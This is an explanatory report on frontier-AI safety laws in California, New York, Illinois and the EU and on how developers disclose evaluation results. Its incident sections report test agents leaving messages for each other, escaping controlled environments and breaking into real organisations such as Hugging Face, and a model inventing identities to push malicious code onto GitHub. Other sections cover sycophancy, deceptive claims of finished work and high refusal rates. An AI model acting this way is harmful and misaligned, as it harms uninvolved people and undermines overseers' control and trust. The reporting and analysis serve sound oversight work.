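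A developer does not have to file an incident report solely because a test result is worrying. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, but the law excludes deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it. A developer that finds an unreleased model could help someone build a weapon can therefore wait to report the result until its next scheduled summary or the model's release. A chemical company with comparable evidence about a product would normally have to tell EPA within 30 days.

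### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Davis Polk, a law firm, Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators pass amendments they had already agreed on with her. She signed those amendments in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments brought the law closer to SB 53, but it gives developers 72 hours to report incidents, while SB 53 gives them 15 days. An office within the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the law and enforce parts of it alongside the Attorney General. The maximum fines are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Hochul's announcement of the law.

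Illinois copied much of SB 53 in July 2026 and added an annual independent audit, which has no equivalent in California or New York, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must have expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial interest in the developer, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the findings. The audits start in 2028. Requirements that start in 2027 include a ban on false statements about catastrophic risk and an annual filing of the developer's identity and ownership, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*.

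The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer published a framework, followed it and made the required reports, and also assesses the developer's internal controls. The audit does not test the model's safety. If the developer commits to one weak test in its framework and runs it, the auditor can report full compliance. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days of receiving it. The Act entitles state officials only to redacted reports, although National Law Review's summary states that the state receives full ones.

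The bill passed the Illinois House 110–0 with support from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Representative Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, replied that specialist firms and large accounting companies could do the work. That reply does not address which standards they would use. Under the Act, auditors would mainly measure a developer against its own framework.

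Illinois also starts its 72-hour deadline earlier than California starts its 15-day one. Illinois counts from when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, while California counts from the incident's discovery. Under the Illinois rule, a developer therefore gains less by delaying the investigation that would confirm the incident. Clorox and its regulator disagreed over a similar point in the Pine-Sol case.

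### The European Union's testing mandate

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups SB 53, the RAISE Act and parts of the EU AI Act as laws that generally require developers to assess and disclose how they manage risk. But the EU Act goes further on testing. Since August 2025 it has required developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, and to carry out and document adversarial testing (red-teaming). It presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

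The Act sets no pass mark and names no benchmark. A code of practice published in July 2025 is more specific. Developers that sign it agree to examine at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They can use methods such as question sets, simulated tasks, red-teaming, and trials that compare what people can do with and without the model. Signing is optional, but developers that do not sign must show in another way that they comply with the Act.

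Signatories send a detailed report on each model to the EU's AI Office, while the public gets a summary at most. The Act set August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| Law | Must the developer run a particular test? | Deadline for reporting incidents | Independent check | Maximum fine |
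|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California, SB 53** | No; it follows its own framework | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Developer describes its approach to outside testing | $1 million per violation |
| **New York, RAISE Act** (from 2027) | No; it follows its own framework | 72 hours | No compulsory audit | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| **Illinois** (mostly from 2028) | No; it follows its own framework | 72 hours, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Annual audit of compliance | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
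| **EU AI Act and code** | Yes, evaluation and adversarial testing, but with no fixed benchmark | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | Outside evaluation under the code, with exceptions | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |

### Whether the state laws reward promising less

A developer can be punished under SB 53 for breaking its own framework, but the law sets few requirements for how demanding the framework must be. A developer that promises ten tests and runs nine has broken the law and could be fined, while one that promises four and runs all four has complied.

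The reporting rules add to this incentive. A developer's transparency report must summarise the assessments carried out under its framework, but can generally leave out the results of extra tests that the framework does not cover. If the developer adds an optional test to the framework, it must then run the test and report it. A cautious lawyer might therefore recommend listing only a few tests, or saying that the company will consider outside testing where appropriate. The nuclear industry's groundwater guidance had the same weakness, since it asked operators only to "consider" where to place their wells.

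The rule on internal use, by contrast, covers *any* assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, whether or not the framework mentions it, so a developer can't avoid the duty by promising less. It could do so only by not assessing the risk, which is the testing paradox again, although its framework must at least explain how it assesses such risks. The incentive not to assess is probably weak, because the summaries go only to officials and the developer needs to know whether its own staff can use the model safely.

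Other pressures discourage developers from promising less. Frameworks are public, so customers, investors and journalists can see when a company promises less than its rivals. A developer that weakens its framework must publish a reason, and it cannot make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The fines are also small. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just counts as large, so avoiding it may not be worth the embarrassment of publishing a framework that promises little. But a fine that small is also too little to force a company to keep an expensive promise.

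John Bailey defends the state approach in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. He calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. For example, a law that named a specific benchmark in 2025 might now require a test that every new model passes. Ziosi and colleagues add in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, that developers hold much of the technical expertise and that SB 53 is meant to produce evidence that later rules can draw on.

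Both arguments are good reasons not to write a particular benchmark into a statute, but weaker reasons to let each company decide which dangers to test for. A law could name the danger and leave the method open, as the European code does. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, so it is too early to tell whether developers are promising less. The Illinois audit could give developers more reason both to keep their promises and to make fewer of them, because it makes a broken promise more likely to be discovered.

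### Federal pre-emption

Congress can override (pre-empt) state laws, but it has not done so for frontier AI. Commonplace's *The Patchwork Myth* describes two failed attempts in 2025. The Senate rejected the first by 99 votes to 1, and supporters withdrew the second from the annual defence bill after public opposition. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a consensus is nevertheless emerging around published safety frameworks, with similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

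President Donald Trump tried to discourage state AI laws by executive order in December 2025. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026) reports that the order created a task force to challenge state AI laws that were not "minimally burdensome". It also directed the Commerce Department to explore withholding broadband funds from states with "onerous" AI laws. States had still enacted 109 AI laws by 1 July 2026, compared with 121 by the same date a year earlier.

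The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft bill released in June 2026, would pre-empt some state laws on AI development for three years. It would build a national system on the states' approach and leave many other state AI laws in place, according to Mondaq's *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI* (2026). Mondaq also reports that a later executive order adopted a voluntary standard for frontier safety. In early December, the podcast host Rob Wiblin thought that pre-emption was practically ruled out for the rest of the congressional session and that a court challenge was the bigger risk (*California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*).

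California can accept an equivalent or stricter federal standard for incident reports, but Illinois will accept one only if it also requires independent audits.

### What California proposed in November 2026

On 18 November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that would make testing mandatory. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) proposes that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline safety standards. Companies would have to undergo independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. The announcement followed dozens of incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems.

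Under the plan, licensed private organisations would turn the state's standards into test procedures, apply them to the models and send unredacted findings to regulators, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. A developer could no longer reduce its legal duties below the baseline by promising less. Test details could still change without a new statute, which partly addresses Bailey's concern that technology changes faster than prescriptive rules.

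The plan also addresses who chooses the auditor. Rif Saurous, who works for METR, told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers because they want more work. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the recommendations ask the state to consider assigning evaluations itself and would let it revoke auditors' licences. They would also cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees.

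Other proposals would let officials order an immediate shutdown of models in an emergency, subject to court review. They would also let the state limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI, and require developers to disclose how much computing power they devote to automating that work.

None of this is law. Newsom said on 23 November that he had drafted legislation and wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, before he left office, according to Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. But the new legislature meets only briefly on 7 December and breaks until 4 January, when Governor-elect Xavier Becerra takes over. Chris Micheli, a legislative expert interviewed for KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026), expects lawmakers to take up AI then. Becerra has pledged to strengthen the state's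 AI rules, according to Wiblin.

California has already passed two laws that would support such a system. One sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and the other creates a register of AI auditors and standards for their independence. Neither law creates the compulsory testing programme that Newsom recommends.

### What developers test by choice

The American frontier laws cover a narrow set of dangers. A chatbot that worsened the mental health of thousands of people in separate conversations would not meet SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, which requires a single incident. Developers nevertheless test for several problems of this kind and publish some of the results in system cards. OpenAI's 2025 documents for GPT-5, a model it has since replaced, show what these tests involve:

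| Subject | How OpenAI or an outside tester measured it | Nearest legal duty |
|---|---|---|
| **Users' mental health** | Graded the model's replies in difficult conversations about self-harm, psychosis and emotional dependence | State companion-chatbot laws require safeguards against self-harm |
| **Excessive agreement with users** | Scored replies for flattery and uncritical agreement | No test named in the state frontier laws |
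| **Deception** | Checked whether the model's reasoning matched what it told the user | The EU code covers harmful manipulation and loss of control |
| **Long tasks** | Timed skilled people on the same tasks and found the length at which the model succeeded half the time | Reportable under SB 53 if part of a catastrophic-risk assessment under the framework |

Testing for sycophancy, or excessive agreement with users, became standard after a failure at OpenAI. In April 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but the company released it because formal tests and trials with users looked good. OpenAI later admitted that its pre-release checks had not included a test for sycophancy.

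The August 2025 system card for GPT-5 did report sycophancy results. On OpenAI's scale, where a lower score means less sycophancy, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main version of GPT-5 scored 0.052. OpenAI also estimated from a sample of real conversations that sycophantic replies had become 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The estimate from real conversations is more useful to a customer, because a model can do well on test questions that don't resemble ordinary conversations.

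To test for deception, OpenAI examined conversations similar to those of real users and flagged replies that contradicted the model's written reasoning, such as a claim to have done work it had not done. It flagged 2.1% of replies from the reasoning version of GPT-5, down from 4.8% for an earlier model, o3. The method can miss deception that leaves no sign in the written reasoning.

METR tested GPT-5 on long tasks, mostly in software. It estimated that the model would succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours 17 minutes, with a plausible range from about one hour to four and a half. This measures ability rather than harm, but it matters for safety because a model that can work longer without help can also do more damage before anyone notices a mistake.

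A developer therefore partly decides which of its tests are compulsory. If its framework uses long tasks to judge whether a model could escape human control, SB 53 requires it to follow that plan and summarise the result. The state frontier laws do not require it to publish a score when it runs the same test to advertise the model to programmers.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how often ChatGPT users showed signs of serious distress. They came two months after the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued the company. SB 53 had not yet taken effect and would not have required the estimates even if it had.

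OpenAI worked with mental health clinicians to define the signs it was looking for and the responses it wanted from the model. It then estimated how common those signs were among people who used ChatGPT in a given week. The company had recently put its weekly users at about 800 million, which gives a rough number of people for each percentage:

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
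|---|---|---|
| **Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent** | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| **Possible signs of psychosis or mania** | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| **Possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT** | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The groups may overlap, so the rows cannot be added. The figures are not diagnoses. OpenAI warned that such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the estimates considerably.

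As a made-up example, suppose 0.10% of users discuss suicidal plans, and the detection method finds 80% of them but also wrongly flags 7 in every 10,000 other users. It would flag about 0.15% of all users, 0.08% correctly and 0.07% wrongly. Nearly half of the people flagged would be false alarms, even though the method was right about more than 99.9% of users. A method that was too cautious about flagging users could just as easily miss many people in danger.

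The estimates also do not show whether ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. People who are already suicidal may turn to a chatbot because it is available at night or they are afraid to tell someone they know. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to follow ChatGPT users over time and compare them with similar people who did not use it. A weekly figure also cannot show whether the same people return each week or different people do.

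OpenAI separately tested the model's replies in a set of deliberately difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. Its automated grader rated 91% of replies from an updated GPT-5 acceptable, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI had chosen conversations on which models tended to fail, so the remaining 9% is not the share of suicidal users who received a bad answer. When several clinicians rated the same reply, they agreed 71% to 77% of the time.

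The company said it would add emotional dependence and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for future models. SB 53 would not make that promise enforceable. It requires large developers to follow their own frameworks for catastrophic risk, and it bans misleading statements only about catastrophic risk and compliance with those frameworks.

Companion-chatbot laws come closer to addressing the problem. Mondaq lists California, Connecticut, New York, Oregon and Washington among the states that regulate chatbots which simulate continuing human relationships, and notes that some of these laws could cover a wide range of general chatbots. California's law, as passed in 2025, requires operators to report each year from July 2027 how many times they referred users to a crisis service. But a chatbot that often failed to recognise suicidal users could make fewer referrals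 than a safer one.

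## Who learns the results of AI evaluations

The staff who run an evaluation usually see the result first. The developer can then keep it private, share it with a few outsiders, or publish it, as OpenAI did with its estimates of users in distress. A result may reach the company's leaders, government testers, other developers, the public, and the people or organisations at risk, though not always in that order. In July 2026, one company noticed an attack on its systems before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible.

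### Company leaders

Several people at OpenAI had seen warning signs before that attack. The company was testing AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, in an environment meant to control their internet access. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages for each other and going online without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity. The staff on call traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop the test.

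On 5 July, investigators found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal software service. OpenAI took the service offline, reported a flaw in it to the manufacturer the next day, and restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. OpenAI writes in its technical report that the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not yet understand the significance of the agents' messages. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets.

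OpenAI acknowledges that it could have responded faster to some of the early signals, and it is centralising its incident handling. Even if no one concealed the warnings, they could fail to prompt action, because staff had to judge how much each finding mattered without seeing the whole pattern. With a reporting trigger set in advance, such as any unauthorised internet access, the May finding could have gone to senior staff automatically.

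Leaders can also discount a warning, as OpenAI did when it released the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

### Government testers

Government testers can test a model themselves or get the results of the developer's tests. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its own tests, but it relies on voluntary agreements with developers for access to their models, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. It has worked with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, among others.

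That dependence could make AISI reluctant to publish unwelcome results, but it has published some. On 28 September 2026, 25 days after OpenAI published its system card for GPT-6 Astra, AISI reported that, in simulations, the model carried out supply-chain attacks without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Such attacks hide malicious code in software that other people install. Readers cannot tell from AISI's publications how many other results it has kept private.

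Developers differ in what they promise to tell governments about their evaluation results. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, compared these promises in November 2025. Anthropic promised to notify a US government body if a model needed stronger protections than the second level of its safety standards requires. Google DeepMind said it would "aim to share" relevant information if a model reached a critical capability level and posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. The institute found no comparable promise from OpenAI, Meta or xAI.

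Google's reporting trigger leaves more to the company's judgement. A model could reach the dangerous capability level without triggering a report if Google thought its safeguards had dealt with the risk. Neither passage the institute quotes sets a deadline. State laws have since added deadlines for reporting incidents, but a worrying test result alone rarely counts as an incident.

In China, companies that offer generative AI have had to report unlawful content to the authorities since 2023, but that rule does not directly cover dangerous capabilities. The Chinese developer Z.ai told the institute that it had also set up contacts at government agencies and a 24-hour protocol for communicating with them about particular risks.

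### Other developers

In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists six participants: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement covers three kinds of information:

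- vulnerabilities, such as a trick that gets past a model's safeguards;
- threats, such as signs that someone is trying to gain access to a model or tamper with it; and
- dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks.

Recipients may use the information only for listed safety purposes, which include designing evaluations, improving safeguards and planning for incidents. A company may not, for example, use what it learns about a rival's weakness in its own advertising. The Forum says the first year of sharing led to concrete improvements at member companies, but gives no examples or figures. In May 2026, it was still exploring how to share information with governments.

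The Forum argues that companies will share less if they fear penalties, lawsuits or losing ground to competitors, so it warns against sharing schemes that accidentally trigger a legal duty to report. The nuclear industry had the same worry when it called its conversations with state officials "informal". Keeping sharing between companies separate from reporting to regulators may make companies more candid with each other, but it also means that six competitors could know about a danger while regulators and the people at risk do not.

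Developers can share results with a rival and the public at the same time. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of each other's models. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that Anthropic found two OpenAI models that would help with simulated requests to plan terrorist attacks and design biological weapons. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of whether they made false statements. Both companies cautioned that the tests were artificial, and Anthropic said its set-up might have disadvantaged OpenAI's models.

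### What the public learns about biological risks

The Forum has also proposed rules for deciding who should see the results of biological-risk evaluations. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* divides the information into three tiers:

| Audience | Information |
|---|---|
| **The public** | The research question, general methods, testers' expertise, main findings, overall risk level and limitations |
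| **Trusted networks**, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers | Detailed descriptions of how someone could cause harm, full methods, detailed interpretation, and techniques that testers used to get more out of the model |
| **Those responsible for preventing the harm**, such as the developer and sometimes a government agency | Specific vulnerabilities, training data and private test sets |

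The Forum has two reasons for keeping some information from the public. Details could directly help someone cause harm, which it calls an information hazard, and a report could draw attention to a kind of misuse people had not considered, which it calls an attention hazard. A developer might therefore publish a sample test question with the name of the virus removed.

The right tier can depend on the result. Some experts the Forum consulted want more openness when a developer says a model cannot do something dangerous, because outsiders need to check the claim and the details are less likely to help an attacker. When a model crosses a danger threshold, a developer may publish little more than the overall risk level. For example, OpenAI announced on 1 September 2026 that Astra had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would initially get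 the model's most powerful cybersecurity capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

The public therefore gets the most detail about reassuring results and the least about alarming ones. Sellers of ordinary products also publish good news more readily than bad news, but an AI developer can have a legitimate safety reason for doing so. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a missing detail would have helped an attacker or embarrassed the company. Publishing the overall risk level in every case would reduce this problem. The Forum generally recommends publishing it, but makes exceptions for findings that would reveal a new threat.

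The Forum suggests that developers could share information about specific vulnerabilities more widely once they have fixed them, or after a set period such as 12 months. Without a set period, a developer that never fixed a fault could keep it secret indefinitely.

The tiers reflect the preliminary views of companies that also have commercial reasons for secrecy. The Forum cites proprietary concerns and the risk of misuse as reasons to keep training data private. It also says many experts wanted developers to publish the techniques they use to improve a model's performance in tests, but there was not enough agreement to put those techniques in the public tier.

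### When models under test attacked real organisations

In several evaluations in 2026, models that were supposed to attack simulated targets attacked real ones. The people at risk then included organisations that had no connection with the test. The testers' own accounts give these dates:

| Tester | When the models acted | When the tester discovered it | When it told those affected | When it told the public |
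|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | Break-in at Hugging Face, 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| **Anthropic, first three incidents** | From April | 24 July | 27 July, except one organisation it could not reach | 30 July |
| **Anthropic, fourth incident** | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September |
| **AISI** | 25–28 July | 28 July | GitHub before publication | 4 August |

#### OpenAI and Hugging Face

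Hugging Face discovered the break-in itself and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found that login credentials collected by its agents matched ones that Hugging Face had replaced after the attack. They told Hugging Face that day.

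Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, counts the delay from the start of the attack. OpenAI told Hugging Face less than a day after making the connection. Both ways of measuring the delay are fair, but the longer one better reflects what Hugging Face experienced. A disclosure deadline that starts at discovery does not shorten the time a tester takes to notice the problem.

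After OpenAI's first announcement, executives at other AI companies pressed for more details. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that OpenAI promised to publish a technical report after a review overseen by its Safety and Security Committee. The technical report was public by 26 August and disclosed the earlier warning signs. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the report also showed that agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers.

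#### Anthropic's review

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. The review found that models had broken into the systems of three organisations after an outside company's test environment mistakenly gave the models internet access. The two organisations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed the break-ins and learned of them from Anthropic.

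Anthropic later found the fourth incident in a set of test runs that had been missed in the review. The incident had happened in January, so the victims didn't learn of it for more than six months, even though Anthropic reported it soon after finding it. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case of similar or greater severity.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July, it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' behaviour, because the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation. In September, after a fuller analysis, it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way about evidence that their targets were real, and had acted recklessly. Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs, and explained that it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

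A slower announcement might have avoided that mistake, but it would have left the victims unaware for longer. They needed to know that an intruder had taken their credentials, whatever the model had believed. Xcel and Minnesota officials, by contrast, waited almost four months for better information before announcing the tritium leak at Monticello.

Anthropic did not name the organisations and, to protect them, withheld most of the transcripts. It gave the research group METR much wider access, initially for eight weeks, and allowed employees to share confidential information with METR's investigators. It also said it would begin publishing findings about model behaviour regularly, with criteria for what to report and when.

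Meta and Google also disclosed incidents. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) reported Meta's confirmation in August, and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) reported Google's in September.

#### The British government's test

AISI's case differed because the tester was a government body and had given the models internet access on purpose. It had also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure what the models could do. AISI's *unsanctioned agent behaviour during cyber testing* describes 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and an OpenAI model took the other two.

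In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and a GitHub user publicly identified the code as malicious while the agent was still running. The people the agent targeted therefore had to protect themselves before AISI could warn them.

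AISI stopped the tests within an hour of its security alert. Over the following week, it told GitHub, worked with GitHub to notify the users the agent had contacted, and approached other affected parties. It published its account seven days after the discovery. AISI did not say in its public summary when it told the models' developers. On the day of publication, Anthropic said it looked forward to learning more from AISI while it ran its own investigation, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

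The police might also have been told. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* reports that the Cabinet Office, which oversees AISI, did not immediately say whether anyone had contacted law enforcement about possible computer crimes. AISI planned to ask METR for an independent review, which would let someone outside government check its account.

AISI and Anthropic published more detailed analyses on 23 October, almost three months after the discovery. AISI found that Mythos 5 kept attacking even when researchers told it that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the incident from one point, the model began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

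GitHub's users needed the quick notice, but the later analysis was more useful to organisations that run AI agents, because they could learn from it that telling a model its target is real may not stop an attack.

### Weaknesses in the internet's cryptography

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The government also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026).

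On 2 December, the US National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. The companies made their public announcement three days later. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards.

The companies say they found the weaknesses "in recent months" and reported them to the government "promptly", but they are withholding the exact dates of discovery and their methods. Outsiders therefore cannot check how prompt the report was or tell how long the public waited.

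The reason for withholding the methods is much stronger here than in most of the cases above. A company can often repair a faulty program within days, and publishing the fault then does little harm. Replacing cryptography takes far longer, and attackers could use a published method in the meantime. OpenAI and Anthropic had expected to take several years to switch to the new standards, and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027.

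Anthropic had been more open about a less dangerous discovery. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published in July 2026, describes attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a simplified version of AES, a widely used encryption method. Neither attack affected systems in use, so publishing them put nobody at immediate risk.

Banks, hospitals and other organisations can respond to the December announcement by adopting the post-quantum standards. But they cannot easily decide which systems to replace first if they don't know which methods are weak. Ordinary customers can do even less, since they depend on the companies that hold their data. Governments and companies now have to warn the public without causing panic or helping attackers, according to an Axios article summarised in ČT24's *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů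 AI*.

### Users and the state lawsuits

Secrecy about methods does not explain why users might know little about how a chatbot handles a mental health crisis. Learning that a model sometimes gives bad advice about suicide lets users and parents take precautions, and it does not give anyone a means of harming others.

Eight American state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida did so in June. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with states on industry-wide policies. The company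 also faces more than a dozen private lawsuits over alleged harm.

It is not yet clear how much OpenAI's internal test results will matter in the state cases. The states can use ChatGPT's conversations with users to argue that it was unsafe, and OpenAI's public statements to argue that the company misled people. Test results could help them show what the company knew when it made those statements.

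Some results are already public, including the October 2025 scores for how two versions of GPT-5 handled difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. A state could cite the earlier version's lower score as evidence that OpenAI knew of a problem. OpenAI could answer that it had looked for the problem, published what it found and improved the model. If courts disregarded that answer, developers would have a reason to test or publish less, which is the penalty for knowledge that Wagner described.

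Users may also not see published results. OpenAI could message Hugging Face directly, but ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, and few of them are likely to read a long technical document. OpenAI could show users a warning inside ChatGPT, but the parents of a child who uses it might never see the warning.

A lawsuit can also reveal results that a company never published, because the opposing side can demand internal documents. The EPA learned what DuPont knew about PFOA this way.

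## Whether published AI test results can be relied on

A developer can publish only accurate test results and still give readers a false impression of its model. It chooses which dangers to test for, how hard to push the model, which scores to publish and how much of its own reasoning to explain. Outsiders have found problems with all four choices in reports from 2025 and 2026.

### How an accurate report can mislead

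A developer that does not test for a danger has no bad results to report about it. In its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute criticised xAI for having no data on whether its models could do AI research, and recommended that the company broaden its tests. A model with that ability could help to build more powerful successors. Readers cannot tell from xAI's other scores, however accurate, whether its models have it.

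A test can also understate what a model can do. Elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full abilities, takes clear instructions, the right tools and often several attempts. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) compares scores on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. METR got 0.51 from Claude Sonnet 3.6, while Anthropic got 0.21 from the same model and 0.24 from its newer Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, assumed that Anthropic had drawn less out of the model. He allowed that there might be a good reason, but thought the company should have given it.

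Anthropic left out important scores in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic treated attacks on simulated computer networks as a key indicator of catastrophic risk, and the earlier Sonnet 3.7 had passed two of the three networks in one set of tests. For Opus 4, Anthropic wrote only that performance was "generally higher" on all three, so readers could not tell whether it had passed every one.

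In 2025, OpenAI published its models' scores on four biology tests without explaining why they fell short of its threshold for high risk, or what result would have crossed it. It said the models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, which would have crossed the threshold. Its o3 model did so well on one test that the test was becoming less useful. On the other three, OpenAI's results matched or substantially exceeded those of human experts.

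### Stein-Perlman's criticism

Stein-Perlman concluded that reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic mostly did not support the companies' safety claims. His main complaint was about how the companies interpreted their results. Google DeepMind, for example, said that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous abilities related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but the only scores it shared came from six multiple-choice tests. It did not compare the model with human experts or say what would change its conclusion.

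He also objected to giving a model only one attempt at each AI research task. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A model that succeeds one time in ten has about a 65% chance of solving the task at least once in ten such attempts. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only AI research test, then recalculated it with several attempts and got about 0.72. The higher figure is more realistic when the user can recognise a successful attempt, as a programmer often can by running the code, and less realistic for a laboratory procedure that a novice cannot check.

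A test can lead to a correct conclusion even if it is too weak to support it. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better methods of drawing out the model's abilities, performance on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Meta was right that the model lacked dangerous abilities, but its tests could not have established this.

Stein-Perlman admitted that he had picked his examples of poor elicitation because they were bad, since the companies published too little for a systematic analysis. His examples show that poor testing happened, but not how often. One reader defended the companies' high thresholds, arguing that short tests leave out the long-term memory and continual learning that real work requires, so a model could beat experts on a test and still be of limited help to a criminal. That may be right, but the companies should have made the argument themselves.

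### What had changed by late 2026

The leading developers now acknowledge some dangers they once said their tests had ruled out. Anthropic accepts that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 could help someone make a known weapon, and OpenAI gives GPT-6 Astra a critical rating for cybersecurity. For these dangers, it matters less if a test fails to bring out a model's full abilities, because the developers no longer rely on a low score. Readers need to know whether the safeguards work.

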